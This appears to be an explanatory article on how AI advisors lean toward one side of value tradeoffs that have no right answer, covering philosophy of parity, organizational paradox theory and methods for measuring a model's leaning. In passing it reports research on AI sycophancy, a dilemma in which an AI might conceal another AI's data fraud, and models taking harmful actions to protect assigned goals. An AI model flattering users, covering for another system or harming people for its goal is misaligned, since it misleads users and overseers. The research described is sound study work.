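# Default leanings of AI advisors on value tradeoffs without right answers

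## What it means for a tradeoff to have no right answer

An AI advisor is a language model that a person or organization uses to recommend a course of action. Many of the questions people bring to these advisors are value tradeoffs, such as profit now against investment for later, or security against growth, where more of one good thing means less of another. Sometimes neither facts nor shared standards settle how much of each to choose, so no recommendation is the right one. Models often recommend something anyway, and each tends to favor the same side repeatedly. This stable tendency is called a leaning. The two sides of a tradeoff, such as control and flexibility, are called its poles.

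Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. They then train it further on answers preferred by human raters or by other models standing in for them. When answering, the model usually draws each token at random, weighted by probability, so its answer to the same question can vary from one run to the next, and a single answer is weak evidence of a leaning. *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) accordingly represents a model's decision D between two actions, A1 and A2, in context C as a probability distribution, p(D | A1, A2, C).

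### The weights that the question leaves out

Suppose the manager of a company with a head office and a dozen local teams asks an AI advisor whether to tighten central control or give the teams more freedom. A simple way to model the choice is a weighted sum:

V(a) = w1·control(a) + w2·flexibility(a)

Here *a* is an option, control(a) and flexibility(a) are scores for how much of each good it delivers, and the weights w1 and w2, which add up to 1, express how much each good matters. Suppose tightening scores 8 on control and 3 on flexibility, while freeing the teams scores 4 and 9.

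| w1 (control) | w2 (flexibility) | V(tighten) | V(free the teams) | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 6.5 | 5.5 | Tighten |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 | Tie |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | Free the teams |

The scores are the same in every row, and the recommendation flips. Nothing in the manager's question fixes the weights.

The result under equal weights depends on the scale used for flexibility, which is arbitrary, so equal weights aren't neutral. If the manager marks flexibility out of 5 instead of 10, the two flexibility scores become 1.5 and 4.5. Equal weights then give 4.75 for tightening and 4.25 for freedom, the opposite of the last row. A halfway arrangement that scores 6 on both goods is no safer. It totals 6 under every weighting in the table, so one of the two original options beats it except at the weighting where they tie.

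Venugopal (2026), in *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models*, calls a prompt like the manager's semantically underdetermined, meaning that more than one answer is compatible with its facts and premises. One of Venugopal's examples is whether a company should prioritize profit or employee well-being. Any single answer, including "a balanced approach", assumes weights that the user never gave, so Venugopal sees a conflict between correctness, freedom from bias and usefulness. Even the claim that both options are equally good needs support.

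### Missing facts and differing priorities

The simplest reason a tradeoff has no right answer is that the manager has left something out. Two local teams may have concealed losses last year, or customers may be leaving because every refund needs a signature from head office. Facts like these can change the scores enough that one option wins under any sensible weights. The missing fact may also be about the manager's priorities. If the company has already decided that quick local response matters most, the weights exist and the manager just hasn't included them in the prompt. In both cases, a follow-up question could produce a right answer.

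More facts do not help when people agree on how well each option meets each goal but disagree on how much each goal matters. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes a study in which Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for allocating liver transplants, using historical US data. Sharing organs across wider areas gives the sickest patients a fairer chance wherever they live, but it lengthens transport and raises the risk to the organ. The simulation could eliminate policies that were worse on some count and better on none. Among the remaining policies, any that did better on one count did worse on another, and the researchers left the choice among them to policymakers. Two policymakers could accept every number in the simulation and still choose differently without either being mistaken.

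Several studies of language models describe such differences in priorities using a scheme from the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In 1992 he arranged ten basic human values in a circle: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Neighboring values share a motive. Values on opposite sides tend to conflict, so people who give one great weight usually give the other little. Self-direction and stimulation are opposite security, conformity and tradition, while achievement and power are opposite benevolence and universalism. In the manager's question, freedom for the teams roughly corresponds to self-direction, and central control to security and conformity. Schwartz's circle describes how priorities vary and gives no basis for calling one person's priorities more correct than another's.

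(Organization theorists study a further kind of tension, paradox, in which the two demands persist and each depends on the other.)

### Options without a ranking

Two options may have no ranking even when the manager supplies every relevant fact and decides alone, so that neither ignorance nor disagreement is the problem. On the usual view, if two things can be compared, either the first is better, the second is better, or they are equally good. In *The Possibility of Parity*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2002) calls this the Trichotomy Thesis and argues against it. She holds that two comparable options can stand in a fourth relation, which she calls "on a par".

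The case for parity starts with the small-improvement argument, which Ronald de Sousa, Joseph Raz and others had already used. Let A be tightening control and B be freeing the teams.

1. A is neither better nor worse for the company than B.
2. A+ is the same plan as A with $1,000 off the price of the reporting software. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is still not better than B, because a discount of $1,000 does not decide how to run a company.
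4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would be better than B. A+ is better than A and not better than B, so A and B are not equally good.

Together with step 1, this rules out all three of the usual relations: better, worse and equal. Chang's own example compares a career as a corporate lawyer with one as a philosopher, then adds $1,000 to the lawyer's pay. The tie in the table above is different because the totals at w1 = 0.6 are exactly equal, so the smallest discount would break the tie.

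A skeptic can reply that one option is better, or that the two are equal, and the manager just can't tell. Chang first answers with an example about taste. Someone who has tried a cup of coffee and a cup of tea can judge that neither tastes better, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea but not better than the coffee. It is hard to see what fact this person is missing. But the manager doesn't have the authority over what is good for the company that people have over their own tastes, and Chang concedes that the skeptic may accept the coffee case and resist the others. For those other cases, Chang imagines an appointments committee that has read everything two philosophers have written, argued it through, and concluded that neither has shown more talent. The committee has positive evidence that neither is better, and doesn't just lack evidence that one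 is. That gives some support to step 1, though a manager who must forecast the effects of a reorganization is seldom as well informed as the committee.

Even if the argument succeeds, the options may still be comparable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls options *incommensurable* when neither is better and they are not equally good, and *incomparable* when no positive relation of value holds between them. Chang's second argument is meant to show that some incommensurable options are still comparable. Chang supposes that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and that they are not equally creative. Chang then imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly worse than the one before in a single respect, running from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one called Talentlessi. Mozart is far better than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable.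 One small change in one respect can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the line, including Michelangelo.

This resembles the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else. That puzzle arises because "heap" is vague, and the main objection to parity is that "better" may be vague too. It may be neither true nor false that tightening control is better for the company, just as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald. John Broome and many other philosophers explain hard cases this way. The explanation is appealing partly because everyone already accepts that words are vague, so it needs no new relation.

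Chang replies by comparing how each kind of case could be settled. If someone must sort a borderline man into "bald" or "not bald", a coin toss will do, and two people who sort him differently don't really disagree. But a coin toss over the manager's question leaves open which arrangement is better for the company, and two directors who answer it differently can go on giving each other reasons. Chang calls what the coin leaves open "resolutional remainder". Twenty years later, *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* defended this reply at greater length and added an argument about changes of mind. Suppose the company frees its teams this year, then tightens control next year on slightly worse terms than those it first turned down. Each choice was between options on a par, yet the company ends up with a worse version of something it could have had. Vagueness theorists count this sequence as a mistake,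 but Chang considers it permissible because hard choices are the points at which people may change direction, even if they lose something by it.

The second argument will persuade mainly those who already find the reversal reasonable. The first is stronger, but it depends on the premise that a coin toss can always settle vagueness. Magnell (2024), in *Vague Disagreements*, denies that defenders of vagueness must accept this premise. Chang replies that they would then need a new account of what vagueness is. Other philosophers deny that options can lack a ranking. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, in *The case for comparability*, argue from the way comparatives work in ordinary language that, of any two things that are good to some degree, one is at least as good as the other. Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, have answered one set of their arguments.

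This dispute is unsettled, but much of it makes no difference to the manager. If the options are on a par, or if "better" is vague between them, there is no correct recommendation. If Dorr and colleagues are right and the difficulty does not come from vagueness, there is a correct recommendation, but an advisor that cannot find it has no basis for announcing one. The theories differ on what to do next. Chang argues in *Human in the Loop!* that a machine facing mere vagueness could toss a coin, whereas one facing a hard choice should recognize it as hard. She adds in an interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), that the machine should then present the choice to people, who resolve it by committing to one of the options.

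### Telling real cases from apparent ones

Wang, borrowing a test from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, counts a choice as hard only if some permissible ways of weighing the values favor one option and other permissible ways favor the other. It isn't enough for each option to be better in some respect. Wang's counterexample is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, where the cake is better in one respect but no one finds the choice hard. If any w1 between 0.5 and 0.7 is reasonable for the manager's company, the question meets this test. It also fits the small-improvement argument, because raising tightening's control score from 8 to 8.2 doesn't settle the choice. Tightening's total at equal weights becomes 5.6, still below 6.5, while at w1 = 0.7 tightening still wins. A single fixed pair of weights can't produce this result, because a weighted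 sum always yields a winner or an exact tie.

The choice between the short term and the long term fails the test when a firm is three weeks from insolvency. For a healthy firm, putting its cash into a product due in two years might score 3 on short-term health and 9 on long-term growth, while keeping the cash might score 8 and 4. A firm with three weeks of money left will be gone before the product is ready, so investing in it scores about 0 on both. Keeping the cash and talking to lenders might score 6 and 3, which is better under every weighting, even one that counts only the long term. Unless the product could itself bring in rescue money, the question has a right answer, and an advisor that replies "it depends on your priorities" is wrong.

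If the firm had not mentioned its bank balance, the same question would have seemed to have no right answer. The manager's question could also be missing a deciding fact, such as an order from a regulator to place all safety approvals under one office by the end of the month. Published dilemmas can leave out such facts too. Tang and colleagues take one from a dataset called DailyDilemmas, in which an AI system in a medical laboratory discovers that another has falsified data to make an experimental drug look better than it is. It can report the fraud, or conceal it to protect sick children who depend on the drug. They present this as a conflict between truthfulness and protection, with no universally correct answer. But whether concealment protects the children depends on whether the drug works, and the falsified results are a reason to doubt that it does. If it doesn't, both values favor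 reporting, so at least part of the apparent conflict comes from a missing fact.

A model's confidence is a poor guide to which kind of case it faces. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports tests in which models chose with a single token. Most nearly satisfied completeness, the axiom that for every pair either one option is better or the two are equal, although an option's position swayed choices between nearly identical options. A model that ranks everything, including pairs that have no ranking, would be expected to produce the same result. Inconsistent choices are just as hard to interpret. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) studied seven models on four tasks and found that a mixture of several orderings often explained the inconsistencies better than random noise around a single ordering.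 Such a mixture resembles a set of permissible weightings only in form because, as Wang points out, choices alone cannot distinguish options without a ranking from options that are equal or merely uncertain.

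## Paradox theory: why organizations need both sides of a tension

A manager who tightens central control this year will probably have to revisit that decision next year, because local teams will still need room to respond to their customers. Organization theorists call many recurring tensions like this one paradoxes. Logicians use the word differently, for sentences such as "I am lying", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. *Toward a Theory of Paradox* (Smith and Lewis, 2011) defines paradox as "contradictory yet interrelated elements that exist simultaneously and persist over time", a definition that later work on organizations often quotes. If control and flexibility fit this definition, a single decision can't settle the tension between them, and a company that wants lasting success has to look after both.

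### Four types of tension, three questions

Smith and Lewis sort paradoxes into four types. Learning tensions are between what an organization already does well and what it has yet to develop. Organizing tensions concern how to arrange and direct work, and belonging tensions are between the individual and the group. Performing tensions arise when people, such as customers and regulators, want different results from the same organization.

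The conflict between the short term and the long term is a learning tension. Miron-Spektor, Ingram and colleagues (2018) classify it this way in *Microfoundations of organizational paradox* and give an employee's account of it, in which investing in a product would hurt its profitability for some time but not investing could lose the business. Control against flexibility usually counts as an organizing tension, though the boundaries between categories are loose. The questionnaire they designed lists being flexible while following tight company rules as a performing tension. The classification depends largely on who faces the problem, since head office has to design a structure, while an employee has to deal with an annoyed customer and follow the rules.

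Management theorists have asked three questions about such tensions. The oldest, "A or B?", assumes that one side is simply the better way to run an organization. Carmine and Smith (2021), in *Organizational Paradox*, date the second to the late 1960s, when scholars including Joan Woodward, Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch introduced contingency theory and asked under what conditions a manager should choose A or B. The central idea is that an organization performs well when its structure, strategy and leadership fit its circumstances. A contingency theorist would ask the manager how much the dozen local markets differ and how quickly they change. Similar, stable markets favor central rules, and varied or fast-moving ones favor local freedom.

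*Paradox as a Metatheoretical Perspective* (Lewis and Smith, 2014) adds the third question: how can we support both A and B? It compares the answers on exploitation, which means making the most of existing products, and exploration, which means searching for new ones. Contingency theorists think that the right time or place for each activity resolves the tension. In Tushman and Romanelli's contingency model, firms make small improvements for long periods, with short bursts of upheaval and experiment in between. Another contingency model leaves exploration to a separate company. Paradox theorists may also put the two activities in separate units, but they regard the separation as temporary and make senior leaders responsible for connecting the units.

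An advantage of contingency theory is that managers can use it to identify which facts to find out. It also easily handles a firm three weeks from insolvency, where circumstances leave only one sensible choice. Lewis and Smith accept that a contingency approach may suit tensions that are not paradoxes. They also suggest that organization theory may be entering an era beyond contingency theory. That goes further than their concession allows, because someone still has to work out which tensions are paradoxes, and the answer depends on circumstances.

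### Telling a paradox from a dilemma or a trade-off

One classification from research on organization design uses seven features to do this:

- **Dyad:** two demands compete for attention or resources.
- **Contradiction:** they call for opposing actions.
- **Interrelatedness:** each demand shapes the other.
- **Complementarity:** each supports the other, and neither is enough alone.
- **Compatibility:** they can operate together without canceling each other out.
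- **Simultaneity:** both are present at the same time.
- **Push-pull:** moving toward one side strengthens the pull of the other.

| Kind of tension | Features that mark it | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemma | Dyad only | Choose one side |
| Trade-off | Dyad, contradiction, compatibility, push-pull; both present, but below full strength | Settle somewhere in between |
| Dialectic | Dyad, contradiction, interrelatedness | Find a synthesis that ends the conflict |
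| Duality | Dyad, interrelatedness, complementarity, compatibility, simultaneity | Treat the two as parts of one whole |
| Paradox | All seven | Keep both sides at full strength |

"Trade-off" is narrower here than in ordinary speech, where it covers nearly any choice with a cost.

The liver-transplant policies in Wang's example involve a trade-off in this narrow sense. Fair access and short transport require opposite rules about how far an organ may travel, and a moderate distance partly serves both. But the two goals aren't interrelated or complementary, because shorter journeys don't make allocation fairer and fairer allocation doesn't keep organs in better condition.

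The manager's question can have all seven features. Control and local freedom compete and contradict each other, and the company deals with both every day. A clear spending limit from head office lets a team approve a refund without asking anyone, so some control makes flexibility possible. Head office also learns from the teams' improvisations which rules have stopped working, and each new rule leads to more requests for exceptions. If the dozen teams were independent shops that shared only a brand name, control and freedom would support each other much less, and the same question would be closer to a trade-off or a dilemma.

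### The argument for supporting both poles

The case for the third question has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Each pole depends on the other, so neglecting one eventually damages both.
2. The tension persists, and no single decision removes it.
3. Organizations that commit to one side tend to respond to the resulting trouble by committing harder, which makes the trouble worse.
4. An organization that wants its success to last therefore has to support both poles.

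The third premise is psychological. Lewis and Smith write that contradictory demands make people anxious, and that anxious people cling to the side that suits their existing priorities, skills and routines. They may also deny the conflict or push the unwelcome demand onto someone else. This brings temporary relief, but the tension returns, often more strongly, because the organization still needs the neglected side. People then defend their own side more firmly, creating what Lewis and Smith call a vicious cycle.

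Their example comes from Sundaramurthy and Lewis's work on company boards. A board has to both collaborate with the company's executives and control them. If it emphasizes collaboration too much, it slides into groupthink and stops questioning their plans. Too much control breeds distrust between the board and the executives. In either case, decisions and company results get worse, and both groups then hold on more tightly to the habits that caused the decline. For example, a trusting board may decide that a struggling chief executive needs loyalty, while a suspicious one may demand more reports.

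Smith and Lewis call the alternative a dynamic equilibrium, like that of a cyclist who stays upright by constantly steering slightly left and right. People first accept that the tension will not go away. They then alternate between separating the poles, so that each gets proper attention, and integrating them, so that each helps the other. To separate them, a company might give a new product its own team, budget and targets, because managers of the older business would otherwise judge it by this quarter's sales and cancel it. To integrate them, its senior leaders might then use profits from the old product to fund the new one, and let the new team sell to the old customers. Smith and Lewis describe the aim as "peak performance in the present that enables success in the future".

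Lüscher and Lewis's study at Lego shows how people can come to accept a paradox. They worked with middle managers who had to manage teams that were supposed to manage themselves. In "sparring sessions," the managers first treated this as a problem to solve, then as a dilemma that required a choice. When the tension persisted, they began to treat it as a paradox they would have to live with. They ended up setting goals and direction and leaving daily difficulties to the teams. A skeptic could call that ordinary delegation, or even good contingency theory, since it matches control to goals and autonomy to tasks. The sessions may have mattered less for this division of work than for getting the managers to stop looking for a final answer.

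### A one-sided choice can be part of serving both

According to paradox theory, an organization should serve both sides of a tension over a series of decisions, but not necessarily in each one. In a 2014 study of senior leaders, Smith described their decisions as "consistently inconsistent": the leaders favored the existing business at some moments and innovation at others, and kept both going over time. Ashforth and Reingen found a similar alternation in a natural food cooperative whose members were torn between idealism and practicality. Tightening control may therefore be right for a company that has spent three years loosening it. A single recommendation to tighten, whether from a colleague or an AI advisor, isn't a mistake by this standard, but making the same recommendation every year probably is.

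Krautzberger and Tuckermann, in *Managing the paradox of success of both/and approaches*, take this further with ideas from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. They argue that a decision to pursue both exploration and exploitation is itself an either/or choice, because it rules out pursuing only one. They also argue that an either/or decision can make a both/and decision possible later. For example, a company that spends a year focused only on making its main product profitable may then be able to afford research it couldn't have paid for before.

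Krautzberger and Tuckermann conclude that leaders should keep a one-sided approach available as a serious option even when a both/and approach has been working, because success can make people overconfident about whatever produced it. They cite Volkswagen, where other researchers traced dysfunctional behavior in the emissions scandal to overconfidence in a both/and approach. The company had promised diesel cars that were powerful, affordable and clean, but it fitted many of them with software that cheated emissions tests. Krautzberger and Tuckermann's model is theoretical. They knew of studies in which organizations moved from either/or toward both/and, but of none that showed the opposite move or the full combination they recommend.

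### How well the premises hold up

The first premise is easiest to accept for the short and long term. Current sales pay for research, and research supplies the products that will replace the current ones. Some evidence also supports the premise for control and flexibility. After studying more than 40 plants, Spear and Bowen concluded that Toyota's rigid production process makes flexibility possible, because workers monitor it closely and keep testing changes to it. But an economy can need both poles without every organization needing both. Some contingency theorists expect established firms to refine what they have while new firms explore. A particular firm may then specialize, do well for twenty years and close. Whether this counts as failure depends on whose success matters and over what period.

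Where the poles really do depend on each other, the arithmetic of the manager's choice changes. A weighted sum lets a high score on one good make up for a very low score on the other. Multiplying the scores, with the weights as powers, makes a shortage of either more costly:

V(a) = control(a)^w1 × flexibility(a)^w2

With the same scores as before (8 and 3 for tightening, 4 and 9 for freeing the teams, 6 and 6 for halfway), the totals are now:

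| w1 (control) | Tighten | Free the teams | Halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5.96 | 5.10 | 6.00 |
| 0.6 | 5.40 | 5.53 | 6.00 |
| 0.5 | 4.90 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

The halfway arrangement never came out ahead under the weighted sum, but under this formula it wins in two rows and ties in the third. If every reasonable weight lies in this range, it is at least as good as either alternative, whatever the manager's priorities. A question that seemed to have no right answer can therefore have one when the two sides are interdependent. The weights still matter, since tightening wins again at w1 = 0.9. Paradox theorists would hope for something better than halfway, because they expect a mere compromise to be short-lived. The formula only illustrates the premise, and a manager would need evidence that control and flexibility combine in roughly this way at that company.

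The second premise, persistence, is partly true by definition. If a company finds an arrangement that ends a tension for good, the tension wasn't a paradox. In *Paradox Research in Management Science*, Schad, Lewis and colleagues (2016) use persistence to distinguish paradox from dialectics, in which a synthesis can make the original tension obsolete. A paradox remains after a synthesis. For example, a company may design new products that build on its existing markets and still have to divide its money between old and new. The definition is coherent, but it gives a manager little help in advance, because a tension that will last may look the same today as one that a good idea could end next month.

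Some tension also comes from a shortage of money and time. Miron-Spektor and colleagues surveyed 135 product specialists at a large consumer products company in the United States. Each extra point of scarcity on a seven-point scale was associated with a quarter of a point more tension. The statistical model explained only 5% of the variation in tension among the specialists, so scarcity accounted for a small part of it at most. A bigger budget might still relieve some tensions that people attribute to the nature of organizations.

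The third premise, that one-sidedness feeds on itself, has the least direct support. Sundaramurthy and Lewis built their account of boards by contrasting two theories of governance, without following boards over time. Lewis and Smith also mention Enron, WorldCom and Tyco as companies that put profits before process and ethics, but these companies are famous because they collapsed. A fair test would include one-sided companies that prospered, and a separate line of research on "strategic purity" examines when a clear commitment is beneficial. Smith's study of top management teams comes closer to a test. According to *Generic Paradoxical Tensions, Appraisals, Work Motivation, and Performance*, the teams that engaged with both exploration and exploitation led innovation more effectively than those that chose one. This is better evidence that organizations need both sides than that one-sidedness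 feeds on itself, since a team can do worse after choosing one side without having entered a vicious cycle.

Much of the evidence about whole organizations comes from case studies like the one at Lego. Lewis and Smith defend this approach, arguing that statistics built around averages can hide tensions that close observation reveals. Case studies can show how a vicious cycle works, but not how often one-sided organizations fall into it. When Schad and colleagues reviewed 133 articles published between 1990 and 2014, they found plenty of work on the types of paradox, collective ways of handling them, and outcomes. Researchers had paid much less attention to relationships within paradoxes and to how they develop over time, which are the subjects of the first and third premises.

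Even if we grant all three premises, they show only that both poles need support. They don't settle how much each should get this year. A steady balance may not be enough, either. *The Learning Spiral* argues that organizations caught in equilibrium are prone to stasis and demise. It proposes that they alternate between periods of moving back and forth between the poles and periods of rethinking the tension itself.

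### Fuzziness and injustice

Berti and Cunha (2023) argue in *Paradox, Dialectics or Trade‐Offs?* that the concept of paradox is still too fuzzy, which weakens empirical research and makes it hard for paradox scholars to communicate with other fields. Studies that others have grouped together as paradox research support this criticism. One found that Slovenian police officers became less confident and committed when the same people both strongly supported and strongly undermined them. Another found that hotel managers who had friends among their competitors reported higher profits. A hotel may benefit from both friendship and competition, but a police force doesn't need its officers to be undermined. If both situations are paradoxes, the advice to embrace both sides can't apply to all paradoxes.

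The fuzziness also affects the theory's main example of good practice. On a strict reading of the seven features, a leader who favors the old business in March and the new one in June is handling a series of dilemmas, because one side gives way each time. Smith calls the same behavior managing a paradox. When testing the theory, one researcher would therefore count this leader as evidence for both/and management, and another as evidence for well-timed either/or choices.

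Second, Berti and Cunha object to the assumption that accepting a paradox and seeking balance is always the best response. They argue that it narrows the range of responses and may encourage appeasement in the face of injustice. Suppose a hospital cuts a third of its nurses and asks the rest to keep up both speed and quality of care. A consultant could describe speed and quality as a paradox and teach the nurses to be comfortable with it, and the discussion would then leave out the staffing cut. *The Dark Side of Organizational Paradoxes* adds that the advice to accept paradoxes assumes that people are free to choose how they respond. A subordinate whose boss orders them to "take initiative" doesn't have that freedom, because taking initiative on orders is still obedience and ignoring the order is disobedience.

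Berti and Cunha would keep paradox theory and add trade-offs and dialectics to it. In the hospital, someone could then say openly that fewer nurses mean worse care, or the nurses could fight the cut and try to change the arrangement altogether. This seems sensible, but it makes the theory less ambitious, because accepting the tension becomes one response among several and has to be justified each time.

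### Does a paradox mindset help?

Researchers have more statistical evidence about individuals than about organizations. Miron-Spektor and colleagues define a paradox mindset as a tendency to value, accept and feel comfortable with tensions. They developed a questionnaire using eight samples totaling 1,323 people from the United States, Britain, Israel and China. Nine items, including "I am comfortable working on tasks that contradict each other", measure the mindset, and seven measure how much tension a person experiences.

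They then tested whether the mindset changes how tension affects people's work. Direct supervisors rated the job performance and innovation of 91 of the 135 product specialists at the American company. Tension alone predicted neither rating, but the combination of tension and the mindset predicted both. Adding that combination to the statistical model raised the share of differences it explained from 12% to 19% for job performance and from 15% to 23% for innovation. Among people one standard deviation above the average on the mindset, each extra point of tension went with a rating 0.29 points higher for job performance and 0.36 points higher for innovation. Among people one standard deviation below the average, each extra point went with ratings 0.19 and 0.23 points lower, but neither decrease was statistically significant.

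These effects are respectable for a workplace survey, but tension went with reliably better job performance only for roughly the top 18% on the mindset scale, and with reliably worse performance only for the bottom 8%. The figures for innovation were similar. For about seven in ten people, the study found no reliable effect of tension. Across the whole sample, supervisors gave better ratings to people with more of the mindset, with correlations of 0.31 for job performance and 0.33 for innovation.

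The study took its measurements at one time, so it can't show that the mindset caused the better ratings. Success at work may make people more comfortable with contradictory demands. Miron-Spektor and colleagues acknowledge that experiments or studies over time are needed, and their own checks suggested that innovative employees may gain resources and so face less tension. They also point to earlier experiments in which people became more creative when prompted to think in paradoxical terms. Those experiments are better evidence of cause, but they tested creativity on set tasks, not running a company. An employee can also feel at ease with contradictory goals while the company neglects one of them, and none of these studies shows that recommending both poles leads to better decisions than recommending one.

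Research on managers gives some further support. Mayr combined earlier studies of paradoxical leader behavior, in which a leader does seemingly opposite things, such as keeping control while allowing autonomy. This behavior was correlated with better performance and greater well-being among followers. But leaders who manage this may also be good at their jobs in other ways, which could explain the correlation. It is also unclear how people could acquire a paradox mindset. In *Developing a Paradox Mindset in Emerging Leaders*, Halton, Wiewiora and Desouza write that research offers limited guidance on developing it deliberately in management education, and they design a training program to fill that gap.

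A paradox mindset can also do harm. Sleesman (2019), in *Pushing through the tension while stuck in the mud*, studied people who had put resources into a course of action that was now failing. They felt pressure both to continue and to heed the bad news, and someone who enjoys such tensions may feel confident of working through this one. In four experiments, people with more of a paradox mindset were more optimistic and more likely to persist with the failing course. If a firm has three weeks of cash left, such optimism could leave it too little time to talk to its lenders. Both associations largely faded when an alternative was salient.

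## How to define and measure a model's leaning

A model's tendency to recommend one side of a tradeoff counts as a leaning only if it comes from that side's content and remains after order and wording effects average out. Suppose a researcher asks a model the manager's question many times, offering a choice between tightening control and freeing the teams. The model recommends tightening control in 90% of runs when that option comes first and in 60% when it comes second. The average is 75%, so the model's leaning toward tightening control is 25 points above an even split. The order effect is 15 points in either direction from that average.

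Another model might pick A in 65% of runs when A comes first and in 35% when it comes second. This model has an order effect of the same size but no leaning. If the researcher had always put A first, both models would have seemed to favor control, by 40 and 15 points.

### Patterns that resemble a leaning

By chance alone, a model with no leaning will split ten answers seven to three, or more unevenly, about a third of the time. Answers to judgment questions seem especially prone to random variation. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 changed their answers between identical runs when predicting the emoji in a tweet, but stayed highly consistent on mathematical reasoning.

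Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, looks like a leaning when everyone who asks wants the same thing. Researchers can test for it by changing who asks. Suppose a head-office director wants more control and a team leader wants more freedom. A model with a leaning might advise both to tighten control, while a sycophantic model would tell each what they hoped to hear. The ELEPHANT benchmark uses the same idea with personal conflicts from a Reddit forum. As *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) explains, a model shows moral sycophancy when it tells both sides of one conflict that they did nothing wrong.

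Refusals and noncommittal answers can hide a leaning or even reverse it. The share of answers that recommend A is a product:

P(recommends A) = P(takes a side) × P(A, given that it takes a side)

A model that recommends control in 30% of its answers could lean either way. If it takes a side every time, it chooses freedom in the other 70% and leans toward freedom. If it takes a side in only 40% of its answers, it chooses control in 75% of those and leans toward control, though users seldom see this. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, also separate how often a model takes a side from which side it takes, to study when a model does harm to protect a goal. In their simulated office tasks, a low rate of harm came mostly from runs that never resolved the conflict, not from refusals to do harm.

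Some researchers press the model for an answer. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* told a model to choose one of the options when it replied that it had no moral preferences. This method shows which option a model chooses when pressed, but not how often it would give an ordinary user a recommendation.

Finally, a one-sided result may be correct. If 75 of 100 sampled firms are three weeks from insolvency, a good advisor will recommend prioritizing the short term at least 75 times. To distinguish this from a leaning, the researcher has to record which option the facts of each case support.

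### A simple model

A logistic model puts the leaning, the facts and the order into one equation:

logit P(A) = a + b·s + c·o

The logit of a probability P is ln(P/(1 − P)), which is zero at 50% and positive above it. The variable s is how strongly the facts of the case favor A, for example from −2 (strongly for B) to 2 (strongly for A), with 0 as balanced. The variable o is 1 when A comes first and −1 when it comes second. The intercept a is the leaning, b is the model's responsiveness to context, and c is the order effect.

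In the example above, if all the cases are balanced, 90% and 60% become logits of 2.20 and 0.41. Half their sum gives a = 1.30, and half their difference gives c = 0.90. An intercept of 1.30 corresponds to 79%, whereas averaging the two percentages directly gives 75%. Researchers can report either average, as long as they state which one they used.

The table shows how often a model with a large a and small b picks control, compared with a model with a small a and large b. The order term is set to zero.

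| Facts of the case (s) | Model X: a = 2, b = 0.2 | Model Y: a = 0.2, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (strongly favor freedom) | 83% | 2% |
| −1 | 86% | 14% |
| 0 (balanced) | 88% | 55% |
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 (strongly favor control) | 92% | 99% |

Model X recommends control almost regardless of the company's situation. Model Y's recommendations depend mostly on the facts, with only a slight leaning toward control. At s = 1 the two models give the same result, so a researcher whose cases all mildly favored control would find no difference between them. The ratio −a/b shows how far the facts must favor freedom before a model is evenly split. It is −0.1 for Model Y and −10 for Model X, which is far outside the scale.

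The intercept also depends on what counts as a balanced case. If the people rating the cases always overstate the argument for control by one point, Model Y's intercept drops from 0.2 to −1.8, which looks like a strong leaning toward freedom, while Model X's only falls to 1.8. The more responsive a model is, the more its measured leaning depends on these ratings.

A model's usual choice and its responsiveness to context appear to be separate properties. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested 22 models on moral dilemmas in which one option breaks a rule such as "do not kill", then on versions rewritten to stress the benefits of breaking the rule, describe the victims' suffering vividly, or replace strangers with family. Most changes made models 5 to 15 points more likely to break the rule. The increase was about the same whether or not a model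 usually kept the rule in the original dilemmas.

All of those changes were meant to push in one direction, which can hide a lopsided response. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) added matched cues for each option. The cues moved choices by 12 to 18 points on average, compared with 1 to 2.5 points from rerunning the original prompts. In an extreme case, a one-sentence cue moved DeepSeek's rate of choosing one option from 47% to either 2% or 95%, depending on which option the cue favored. On two of the three benchmarks, choices in about 40% of the conditions that had looked neutral shifted more easily toward one option than the other. A single b can't describe such a model, so a researcher may need separate estimates for facts that favor A and facts that favor B.

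Most of these cues were social pressure, such as "I personally would prefer to save" one of the groups. An advisor may be better if it ignores such pressure, but it should not ignore a looming insolvency. It therefore makes sense to keep the user's wishes out of s and give them their own term, d·u, where u is 1 if the user wants A and −1 if the user wants B. The coefficient d then measures sycophancy.

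### A test, step by step

For the manager's question, a sound test would go like this:

1. Sample dilemmas according to a plan, so that the researcher's favorite examples don't decide the result. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) takes 12 pairs of opposing values from Schwartz's circle. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, wrote a dilemma for every combination of seven themes, four roles for the model and eight values, 224 in all.
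2. Present every dilemma in both orders. Swap the labels separately from the positions, so that "A" sometimes marks the second option.
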